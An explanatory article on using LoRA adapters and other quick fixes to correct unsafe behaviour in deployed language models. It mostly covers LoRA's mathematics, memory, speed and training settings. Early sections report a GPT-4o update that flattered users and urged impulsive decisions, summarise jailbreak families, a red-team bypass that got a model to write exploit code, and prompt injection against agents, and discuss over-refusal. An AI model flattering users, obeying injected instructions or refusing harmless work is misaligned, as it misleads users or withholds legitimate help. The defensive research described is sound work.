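# Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and quick safety updates to deployed language models

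## Safety failures in deployed models and the ways to fix them quickly

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the behaviour of a large language model by training a small set of added weights while the model's original weights stay fixed. Developers commonly use it to specialise a model for uses such as medical or legal text. Because the added weights fit in a small file, developers can also use them as a safety patch, which corrects a specific unsafe behaviour between full releases of the model, like a security fix for software. How useful a patch is depends mostly on whether training on a few known failures also stops previously unseen attacks, and on how easily someone can remove the patch or later training can weaken it.

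LoRA is one of several quick fixes, and some of the others are faster. In one well-documented case, a developer corrected a model with hundreds of millions of users in under a week without training anything.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI came to treat this as a safety problem because so many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

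According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, as a stopgap, they changed the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began moving all traffic back to the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt change came a little over three days after the rollout began, and the return to the previous version was complete after about five. For the slower work that followed, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lists changes to training techniques and system prompts, more testing by users before release, and broader evaluations.

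OpenAI could roll back the April update because it ran the servers and had a sound earlier version to return to. The rollback removed the flattery, but it also removed the update's work on memory and fresher information. A rollback cannot fix a fault that the earlier version shares.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model consists mainly of its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. A computer combines them with an encoded form of the input text to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a model with 7 billion weights as about 13 GB. No single weight represents a rule such as "decline requests for malware", so an engineer cannot open the model file and correct a faulty line.

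Training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. OpenAI describes two kinds of fine-tuning for GPT-4o. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with an ideal response, and training makes that response more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

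The sycophancy came from that scoring. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI initially assessed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The pre-launch evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Safety patches carry a similar risk because they are also small, well-meant changes to a model's behaviour, and their makers will catch only the side effects that someone tests for.

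Models learn to refuse much as they learn anything else in fine-tuning. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the refusal training examples are harmful requests paired with safe responses. After enough of these examples, a refusal becomes the likely response to similar requests. This learned tendency can fail when a request's wording or form differs enough from the training examples.

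A jailbreak is an input that exploits this gap to get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) worked with six families of jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. Some use a second language model to rewrite a request until it succeeds, some hide the request in an innocuous task or spread it over several conversation turns, and some write it in code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock: minor ones get a model to do something its developer had blocked only as a precaution, narrow harmful ones expose one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones open up a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

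Researchers usually measure safety failures by the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful output, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is normally another language model. Peng and colleagues used a classifier built on Llama 3 70B, while Arif and colleagues used LlamaGuard-3, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the choice of judge, so an ASR describes a model only against a particular set of attacks. Mou and colleagues ran the same unmodified model, Llama 3.1 8B, through three sets of attacks and got success rates of 18.3%, 10.8% and 24.6%.

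A low attack success rate (ASR) can also be worthless, because a model that refuses everything makes every attack fail. Mou and colleagues came close to this when they gave Llama 3.1 8B full fine-tuning (training in which every weight may change) on 4,000 jailbreak examples with safe responses and nothing else. On the first of those attack sets, the ASR dropped from 18.3% to 0.05%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. Blind guessing would earn about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so the model had probably stopped answering rather than forgotten the answers. When the researchers read through the outputs of models trained this way, they found frequent refusals of harmless instructions, a problem called over-refusal. A lower ASR means little without a measure of over-refusal. Peng and colleagues, for instance, count how often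 a defended system refuses ordinary questions that real users had put to ChatGPT.

### Six fixes compared

The system prompt is the natural first thing to change, since changing it requires no training, but this may fix only part of the problem. Arif and colleagues tested a short safety instruction on three small models that they had deliberately made over-compliant, using 320 harmful requests per model. The instruction cut the ASR from 68% to 28.1% on Llama 3 8B and from 68% to 40.3% on Gemma 2 9B, but only from 70% to 57.4% on Mistral 7B.

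An instruction in the system prompt affects only the conversations that begin with it, and it leaves the underlying tendency in the weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors increasingly often, which OpenAI traces to training incentives. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the system prompt OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 in its coding agent twice told the model to avoid mentioning such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

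An input guard is a separate classifier, usually a smaller language model, that screens each request before the main model answers. Developers can retrain it without changing the main model. Peng and colleagues did so with as few as one observed example of each attack strategy.

Anthropic relied on a classifier of this general kind in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only the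 reported technique, so it is weak evidence that the classifier would block others.

The remaining options change what happens inside the model. A learned prefix is a short sequence of trained vectors that the developer places in front of every input, like a system prompt that need not consist of words. A LoRA patch adds a compact correction to chosen weight matrices. Full retraining produces a new version of the model.

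| Fix | What it changes | Access it needs | Rough time | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | The instructions ahead of each conversation | Control of the deployed service | Hours; same day for GPT-4o | The tendency in the weights; copies that other people run with their own prompts |
| Add or retrain an input guard | Which requests get to the model | Control of the deployed service; examples of the attack | Days to weeks; at most 18 days for Fable 5, outside testing included | Bad answers to innocent requests; copies that run without the guard |
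| Return to the previous version | All the weights at once | A sound earlier version; control of the servers | About a day for GPT-4o | Any fault the earlier version shares |
| Add a learned prefix | Trained vectors ahead of the input | The weights, for training; the model's input layer, for use | 1.7 hours of training on a 7B model (Arif and colleagues) | Users who leave it off; possibly attacks unlike the training examples |
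| Train a LoRA patch | A small correction to chosen weight matrices | The weights, for both training and use | 2 to 2.3 hours of training on a 7B model (Arif and colleagues) | Users who remove it; possibly attacks unlike the training examples |
| Retrain fully | Every weight | The weights, the full training data and a large computing budget | Months; major versions typically come once or twice a year | Attacks that appear after training; old copies still in use |

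The training times for the prefix and for LoRA understate how long a fix would take in practice. They come from a single experiment on reducing toxic language, with a small model and about a thousand training examples. They include data processing and automatic evaluation, but not the time needed to discover the failure, attack the patched model by hand, or roll the result out to customers. The experiment also started with a safer model that could supply good responses to imitate, and Arif and colleagues put that model's training time at roughly a day. A developer facing a new kind of failure without such a model would have to write the safe responses or collect them some other way. It is more reasonable to expect a fix within days than within hours, and even that is a guess for a large commercial model.

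### When a weight-level patch makes sense

Developers need to know which part of a system failed before they train anything, because patching the model is the wrong fix when a badly configured product lets harmful content in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined two software vulnerabilities with a hijack of the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, though it does not say how. The same document covers more than a dozen reports from the UK AI Security Institute on safeguards against biological misuse. The remedies it lists are product engineering, changes to policy enforcement and further training of classifiers, none of which alters the main model's weights.

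Patching the weights becomes reasonable when the model's own behaviour is at fault, the earlier version has the same fault, and neither an instruction nor a guard can deal with it without unacceptable drawbacks. One example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working. A guard that screens only user requests misses the attack because the user's request is innocent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a fix to the weights. After an automated attacker found a new class of injections against the agent in the Atlas browser, OpenAI trained the agent against them and released the new version to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around it. This is evidence that developers patch weights in production, but OpenAI does not say whether it used LoRA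 or how long the training took.

The developer also needs access to the weights, examples of the failure paired with safe responses, and tests for over-refusal and lost ability. A customer who reaches a model only through an online service can usually do little more than change its own prompts and add its own guard. One reason to choose LoRA over full fine-tuning is that it can have smaller side effects. Mou and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on a set of safety examples severely reduced Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score, while LoRA training on the same examples reduced it by only about one point.

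The choice of fix also depends on when the next full release is due. If it is two weeks away, a changed prompt or a stricter guard may be enough until then, even if it annoys some users. If it is six months away, those users would have to put up with the fix for much longer, and the work of training and testing a patch is easier to justify.

The case for a small patch file is strongest when the developer doesn't run the model. A company that runs its own copy won't receive changes to the developer's system prompt or new guards on the developer's servers, but it can install an update. The larger of the two LoRA patches that Arif and colleagues trained has 40 million weights, or about 80 MB at two bytes each, compared with 13 GB for the whole model. The patch only helps if the company chooses to install it. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and change its weights, a person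 who intends to misuse it can leave the patch off.

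## How LoRA changes a model's weights

A LoRA patch is small because training can change each weight matrix only along a small number of directions, so the change can be stored in a compressed form. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced the method as a way to adapt GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model, to particular tasks with fewer computing resources.

### The two small matrices

While a language model processes text, it represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. A weight matrix W with d rows and k columns turns a vector x of k numbers into a vector Wx of d numbers. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where the change ΔW has as many entries as W and each entry can take any value. LoRA leaves W frozen and builds the change from two smaller matrices:

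W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The matrix A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. Training adjusts only A and B, which together form the LoRA adapter for W. The developer chooses the rank r, often 8 or 16, and a constant α that scales the change.

The rank matters because BA is a sum of r terms, as Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains. Each term multiplies one column of B by one row of A, so it responds to one direction in the input and changes the output along one direction. A rank-8 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can therefore respond to 8 independent input directions, while an unrestricted update could respond to 4,096.

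The forward pass is the calculation that takes the model from input to output. For one matrix with an adapter, it computes

h = Wx + (α/r)B(Ax)

W multiplies x as it did before. A multiplies the same x and produces only r numbers, one for each of its rows. B expands those into a vector of d numbers, and the layer scales this vector by α/r and adds it to Wx. Applying A and then B avoids building the large matrix BA during training. After training, a developer can keep the adapter separate or permanently add the scaled product BA to W.

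A model contains many matrices that could take an adapter. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers has four matrices for attention, which moves information between tokens, and two larger ones for the MLP, which processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices.

### A rank-1 example

Suppose that W has the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and that α/r is 1. The adapter has rank 1, so A is a single row, here (1, 1, 0), and B is a single column, here (2, 0, −1). Their product BA has the rows (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). The six numbers in A and B determine all nine entries of BA, and every row of BA is a multiple of A's row.

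For the input x = (3, 1, 5), the frozen matrix gives Wx = (13, 1, 4). The adapter first computes Ax = 3 + 1 = 4, then multiplies B by 4 to get (8, 0, −4). The patched output is the sum, (21, 1, 0).

We can split x into (2, 2, 0), which lies along A's row, and the remainder (1, −1, 5), which is perpendicular to it. If the input is the remainder alone, Ax = 1 − 1 = 0, so the adapter adds nothing and the output is (11, −1, 0) with or without the patch. The whole change to the first output therefore came from (2, 2, 0). For any input, the change lies along B's column, and only its size and sign vary.

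A safety patch therefore changes a matrix's output only when the incoming vector has a component along A's rows. The patch can correct an unfamiliar jailbreak that produces components similar to those of the jailbreaks in the training set, but it adds nothing at a matrix where the jailbreak's vectors are at right angles to all of A's rows. A harmless request with a large component along the same rows also gets the correction, which is one way over-refusal could arise.

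The outcome is less clear in a real model because a patch usually covers many matrices, and a change in an early layer alters the vectors that reach later layers. The algebra explains how a patch could miss a new attack, but finding out how often this happens requires testing.

### How training fills in A and B

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is then zero, so the patched model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

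At each step, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each trainable number on the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. It then moves each number in the direction that reduces the loss. If g is the gradient for the matrix's output h, the gradients for the adapter are

gradient for B = (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) (Bᵀg)xᵀ

where ᵀ turns a column into a row or a row into a column. The gradient for B contains A, and the gradient for A contains B. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and training could never begin. When only B starts at zero, A has no gradient on the first step, but B does.

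In the example above, suppose A starts as (1, 1, 0) and B as zeros, with the same input (3, 1, 5). Suppose also that g = (−1, 0, 0.5), so the loss would fall if the first output rose and the third fell. Ax is 4, so the gradient for B is (−4, 0, 2). With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.5, B becomes (2, 0, −1), the value used above. If g stays the same on the next step, the gradient for A is a multiple of (3, 1, 5), and A's row begins to turn towards the training input.

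Real training is more complicated because it averages over many tokens and normally uses an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. But the directions that occur in the training data still shape A, which is one reason the choice of attacks in that data matters so much.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRA as a gradient compressor. If A stays fixed, each update to B uses the gradient that full fine-tuning would compute for W, with each row compressed by A to r numbers. Multiplying B by A expands the update back to the size of W. Any part of the full gradient outside the directions in A is lost.

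Other starting values are possible. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) compared starting B at zero with starting A at zero. Starting B at zero gave better results on average, and the paper's theory suggests that this is because training then stays stable at larger learning rates. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) found that both matrices can start at non-zero values, which makes training less sensitive to a learning rate that is too low. However, the model then starts with random noise in its weights, which training has to correct. For a safety patch, starting B at zero seems better, since leftover noise would be another possible side effect to test for.

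The factor α/r stops the rank from changing the size of the first updates. A larger rank adds more terms to BA, and dividing by r averages them. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that the early learning curves for different ranks were nearly identical. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and kept it there, because with Adam, changing α has nearly the same effect as changing the learning rate. Later experiments cited by He and colleagues favour α = 2r, which fixes the factor at 2 for every rank.

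Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA. He et al. tested 20 of them in more than 3,000 experiments on language and image tasks, and plain LoRA with well-chosen settings matched or beat most of them. A team that needs a patch quickly probably loses little by using plain LoRA.

### Parameters and file size

For a matrix with d rows and k columns, full fine-tuning trains d × k numbers, while LoRA at rank r trains r × (d + k). A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. Doubling the rank doubles the adapter's size, so a rank-16 adapter has 0.78% as many. Thinking Machines Lab counts about 3 million trainable numbers in rank-1 adapters on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, and about 700 million at rank 256.

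In the best-known example, Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to GPT-3. They used rank 4 and adapted the query and value matrices, two of the four attention matrices in each of the 96 layers. Each matrix is 12,288 by 12,288, so the adapters contain 192 × 4 × 24,576 numbers, or about 18.9 million. At two bytes each, these take up roughly 38 MB, close to the 35 MB they report. The full GPT-3 checkpoint (the file of saved weights) took up 350 GB, about 10,000 times as much. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 GB with LoRA and 35 TB as full copies.

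That saving applies to storage and transfer, and anyone who installs the patch still needs the whole base model to run it.

### Training memory

Full fine-tuning with Adam keeps four numbers in memory for every weight: the weight itself, its gradient, and two running averages that Adam uses to set the step. At four bytes each, that makes 16 bytes per weight. LoRA needs all four only for the adapter, and a frozen weight can take just two bytes. Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, worked out the totals for an adapter with 1% as many weights as the model:

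| Model size | Full fine-tuning, total | LoRA, total | Full fine-tuning, per GPU across 8 | LoRA, per GPU across 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 112 GB | 15.1 GB | 14 GB | 1.9 GB |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 151 GB | 140 GB | 18.9 GB |
| 405 billion | 6,480 GB | 875 GB | 810 GB | 109 GB |

An H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. On one machine with eight H100s, a developer could train a LoRA patch for a 70-billion-weight model but could not fully fine-tune the model. For a 7-billion-weight model, eight GPUs are enough for either method. A small company that maintains its own copy of an open-weight model may depend on LoRA's memory saving, but a large AI company with thousands of GPUs needs it less.

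Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB at two bytes each, so almost all of the remaining memory held the frozen model.

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate vectors that the forward pass produces and the gradient calculation needs later. LoRA does little to reduce these because the gradient for A requires the full input x, even though the gradient for B requires only Ax, which is r numbers per token. Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-LoRA*, identify these stored inputs as the main remaining use of memory in LoRA training. They replace the stored x with Ax and a small matrix that approximately reconstructs x from it, which cuts peak memory by up to about 20% compared with standard LoRA.

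Because of activations, measured memory savings can be much smaller than the sevenfold drop in the table. When Biderman and colleagues ran both methods on eight H100s, LoRA reduced peak memory by about 40% with small batches of training text, but only about 15% with large batches, which produce more activations.

QLoRA (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) also shrinks the frozen weights, storing each in 4 bits instead of 16, which leaves only 16 possible values. It spaces those values to suit the bell-shaped distribution of trained weights and gives each block of 64 weights its own scaling constant. For each multiplication, the computer temporarily converts the weights it needs back to 16 bits. Gradients pass through the frozen weights to the adapter, which stays in 16 bits. This cut the memory for fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits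 on a single GPU, and the results matched 16-bit fine-tuning in the paper's tests. The saving is limited to training, because QLoRA converts the base model back to higher precision at inference (*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, 2024). Rounding also makes the 4-bit model slightly different from the 16-bit one, so a developer who trains a patch this way should test it on the exact weights that users will run.

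### Computation and speed

LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Take a square matrix with N rows and N columns, and count the multiply-adds (one multiplication plus one addition) for a single token. Full fine-tuning needs three large operations:

1. The forward pass computes Wx, which takes N² multiply-adds.
2. The backward pass computes the gradient for the input x, which earlier layers need. This takes another N².
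3. It also computes the gradient for W itself, which takes N² more.

LoRA skips only the third operation, because W stays frozen. It still needs the second, because the adapters in earlier layers cannot learn without it. The matrices A and B have Nr entries each, and both need all three operations. Each operation takes Nr compute per matrix, which adds 6Nr. The total is 2N² + 6Nr for LoRA, compared with 3N² for full fine-tuning.

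With N = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA needs 33.8 million multiply-adds and full fine-tuning needs 50.3 million, so LoRA needs 67% as many. At rank 256 this rises to 79%, and above a rank of about 683 (one sixth of N) LoRA needs more computation than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab, which published this derivation, notes that it omits the calculations inside attention that involve no weights. Both methods have to do these calculations, which can be considerable for long texts, so counting them makes LoRA's percentage saving smaller.

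At ordinary ranks, skipping the gradient for W saves far more operations in training than the adapter adds. He and colleagues appear to contradict this count when they write that LoRA adds operations in training. It does add them to the forward pass, which computes the adapter's output as well as W's.

Measured speeds vary more than the count suggests. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues processed 32.5 tokens per second per GPU with full fine-tuning and 43.1 with LoRA, about a third more. On Biderman and colleagues' H100s, LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) on a single GPU. One forward and backward pass took 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 with full fine-tuning.

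Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *LoRAFusion*, trace the slowdown to memory traffic. The adapter's multiplications are small, but the GPU has to read and write the large activation vectors again for each of them. In their measurements, adding an adapter to a frozen layer increased memory traffic 2.64 times and slowed the forward pass by about 40%. Ranks of 16 and 32 gave nearly the same speed. They combined operations to avoid the repeated reads and writes and trained several adapters together, which made LoRA training 1.47 times as fast on average as in a standard training system.

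LoRA's speed therefore depends on the size of the model, the number of GPUs and the quality of the software. The GPT-3 result is consistent with an observation by He and colleagues that LoRA can reduce communication between GPUs when a model is spread over many of them. For a safety patch, the difference in speed hardly matters. Arif and colleagues trained their LoRA patches in about two hours, so a 15% difference would be 18 minutes. A developer in a hurry gains more from needing fewer GPUs and shipping a smaller file.

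### Why a small change might be enough

These savings are useful only if a model can be usefully changed without full freedom to adjust W. Hu and colleagues had reason to think it could. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) had measured how few adjustable numbers fine-tuning can work with.

"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" treats all the weights of a model as one long vector θ₀. Instead of adjusting every weight separately, it trains a short vector z of d numbers and uses a fixed random projection P to spread its effect over the whole model, so that the new weights are θ₀ + Pz. The paper estimates a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, for example, the target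 is 76.5%.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, required only 207 adjustable numbers to identify paraphrased sentences and 774 to identify questions with the same meaning. Larger models generally needed fewer, and the count also fell as pre-training continued. Aghajanyan and colleagues suggest that pre-training already supplies most of what a task requires, so fine-tuning has to add only a short description of the task.

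This doesn't establish that the change to each matrix has low rank. A random projection spreads 207 numbers over every matrix in the model, and the resulting change to any one matrix will usually have high rank. Conversely, a rank-1 adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix already has 8,192 adjustable numbers. Hu and colleagues further hypothesized that the change has low rank, and tested this on GPT-3. When they adapted the query and value matrices, rank 1 scored 73.4% on turning questions into database queries, and rank 64 scored 73.5%. When they adapted only the query matrices, rank 1 was too small, scoring 68.8% against 70.5% for rank 4. They also warned that a small rank would not suit every task, and gave the example of a task in a language that was not in the model's pre-training data.

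Biderman and colleagues later measured the rank of the weight changes that full fine-tuning produces. They trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variation in each matrix's change. Even at the first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the changes had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, and the rank grew with more data. So full fine-tuning does not naturally produce a low-rank change, at least with that much text. They acknowledge that a low-rank change that works equally well might still exist, and that training on instructions might give a different result. A model also has far less to learn from a safety patch with a few thousand examples.

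The work on intrinsic dimension is good reason to expect that a small adapter can learn a narrow behaviour, such as refusing one type of jailbreak. It is much weaker evidence that the adapter will protect against other types, because Aghajanyan and colleagues tested their models on examples of the same kind as the training data. Their threshold, 90% of full fine-tuning's performance, is also low for safety work. If full fine-tuning blocked 99% of attacks, a patch that was 90% as good would block about 89% and let through about 11 times as many attacks.

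## Choosing the rank, the layers and the learning rate

A developer training a LoRA patch has to choose its rank, the layers to adapt and the learning rate. Poor choices can make LoRA look much worse than full fine-tuning, or damage the model so badly that it stops writing usable text. The best evidence on these choices comes from ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming, so the developer has to judge how well it applies to safety updates.

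### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

For *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for every combination and kept the best, because a single shared rate would have favoured one of the methods. The supervised training used one dataset of general instructions and one of worked reasoning. They compared the loss and did not grade written answers.

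At high ranks, LoRA's loss fell as fast as that of full fine-tuning. At low ranks, it fell as fast at first but then slowed, and it slowed earlier the lower the rank was. The researchers attribute this to small adapters running out of capacity to store what the data contains.

The choice of layers mattered even when the dataset was small. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices in GPT-3, but Thinking Machines Lab got clearly better results by adapting the MLP matrices. Adapter size didn't explain the difference, because on Llama 3.1 8B, rank-128 MLP adapters learned better than rank-256 attention adapters, and each set had about 250 million trainable parameters. Adapting attention as well as the MLPs didn't improve the results further in these tests.

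One possible reason is that most of the model's weights are in the MLPs. A training step on one example changes the prediction for another to the extent that their gradients overlap, and this overlap is summed over all the trained weights. An adapter that leaves out the MLPs leaves out most of that sum, so its learning differs from full fine-tuning from the start.

LoRA also matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab used an algorithm in which the model writes a whole response and receives one score for it, so each response provides roughly one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 responses each therefore provides about 320,000 bits. Hugging Face followed the lab's recipe on a model with 3 billion weights, and the rank-1 adapter earned the same rewards as full fine-tuning over 500 steps.

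A safety patch trained this way could also use a very low rank, but the model has to refuse at least sometimes for training to work. If it complies with an attack in every response, all the responses get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. Supervised training on written refusals doesn't have this problem.

### How much a patch has to learn

Thinking Machines Lab uses two rules of thumb to estimate whether an adapter is large enough. Earlier work on synthetic data found that a neural network can store about 2 bits per weight. Training text usually has a loss of about 1 bit per token, and the total loss over the first pass through a dataset is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to memorise it.

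Suppose a patch uses 4,000 safe responses of 200 tokens each. That is 800,000 tokens, so the adapter has to learn at most about 0.8 million bits. Rank-1 adapters on every matrix of an 8-billion-weight model have about 3 million trainable numbers and could store about 6 million bits, more than seven times the amount required. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, part of the documentation for the company's training service, gives a rougher rule that an adapter should have at least as many trainable numbers as the responses have tokens. The rank-1 adapters also meet this rule, with nearly four trainable numbers per token.

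The estimate probably overstates what the patch has to learn, because refusals resemble one another and the model doesn't need to memorise them word for word. It may also overstate what the adapter can store, because the figure of 2 bits per weight is a maximum reached only after very long training, and a patch trains briefly.

Counting bits also ignores how rank limits the number of input directions an adapter can respond to. A rank-1 adapter has only one, which may not suit two very different kinds of jailbreak, although adapters on different matrices can handle different kinds, and Llama 3.1 8B has 224 matrices to adapt. The estimate covers only the training examples, so it doesn't predict how well the update will work on unfamiliar attacks.

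One result in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* is hard to reconcile with the estimate. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, then measured how often its programs passed a set of tests. At rank 64, the adapters had about 160 million trainable numbers, which should have been plenty. After four passes through the data, the rank-64 model scored 41.7%, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7%. LoRA closed the gap only at rank 256. The researchers had tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so a badly chosen rate probably doesn't explain the lower score at rank 64.

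The groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Thinking Machines Lab compared average loss, but a small difference in loss could decide whether a program works. Safety tests are similar, since a response either contains the harmful material or it doesn't. I would therefore not trust the capacity estimate to pick the smallest rank that works, though it is good evidence that a patch doesn't need a huge one.

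Programming may also be harder for LoRA to learn than refusing, because a model that already refuses most harmful requests has little new to learn from a patch. When Biderman and colleagues trained on a broad mixture of instructions and conversations, even low-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning on chat quality, mathematics and general knowledge.

The test closest in size to a safety patch comes from Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss. None of the four tasks was about safety, and the loss results don't show how many attacks a LoRA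 patch would block compared with full fine-tuning.

They also varied the rank on two of the models. They measured loss in nats, where a difference of 0.01 means that the model gives the correct token about 1% more probability on average. Rank 8 was worse than rank 64 by 0.006 to 0.010 nats, and rank 16 was worse by 0.003 to 0.006. Rank 128 was better than rank 64 by at most 0.0008. These differences are small, and because the researchers kept the learning rate and α fixed, a low rank with its own best settings might do slightly better. They did not grade the outputs of these runs.

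### The learning rate and the batch size

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about 10 times that of full fine-tuning. In a fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models, the ratio was 9.8. The researchers have no good explanation for this ratio. When they tried to derive it, they predicted that it would grow with the width of the model, but it didn't in the experiments.

For runs of under about 100 steps, their preliminary evidence favours a ratio of around 15. B starts at zero, so the adapter learns slowly at first. A short run spends more of its time in this early phase and needs a higher learning rate to compensate.

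O'Neill and colleagues found a larger ratio. Their best learning rate for LoRA was 0.001 for models of every size, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. But they tried rates roughly threefold apart, so they would have measured a true ratio between 10 and 33 as either 10 or 33. A small reproduction on Qwen3-4B, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, found a ratio of about 10 and that lower ranks needed lower learning rates in supervised training.

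The exact ratio matters less than staying away from rates that are far too high. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained Gemma 3 1B on mathematics at rank 128 with many different rates. With 64 examples per update, they got these results:

| Learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 6.9% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% |
| 0.002 | 13.3% |
| 0.0036 | 1.5% |
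| 0.0063 | 0% |

A learning rate about three times too low lowered accuracy by 3 points, one three times too high lowered it by 7, and one six times too high left the model almost useless. O'Neill and colleagues saw similar failures. At a rate of 0.003, 16 runs left Llama 3.1 8B no better than before training. Even at 0.001, the rate they recommend, four runs on one dataset produced text that never ended.

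Their runs lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. When they repeated some runs with a constant rate of 0.001, the loss was higher in all six comparisons, by 0.045 nats on average. At 0.0001 the constant rate was slightly better, presumably because that rate was already too low and lowering it further only slowed training.

A learning rate taken from one paper can be wrong for another setup because α also scales the update. Advice on α conflicts. At rank 64, O'Neill and colleagues got lower loss with α = 32 than with 16 or 64. At rank 256, Biderman and colleagues did much better with α = 512 than with 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried, and they recommend setting α to twice the rank. At rank 16, α = 32 fits both recommendations because it is also twice the rank.

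The batch size is the number of examples used for each update. When Thinking Machines Lab trained models on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help. But both methods did best with small batches.

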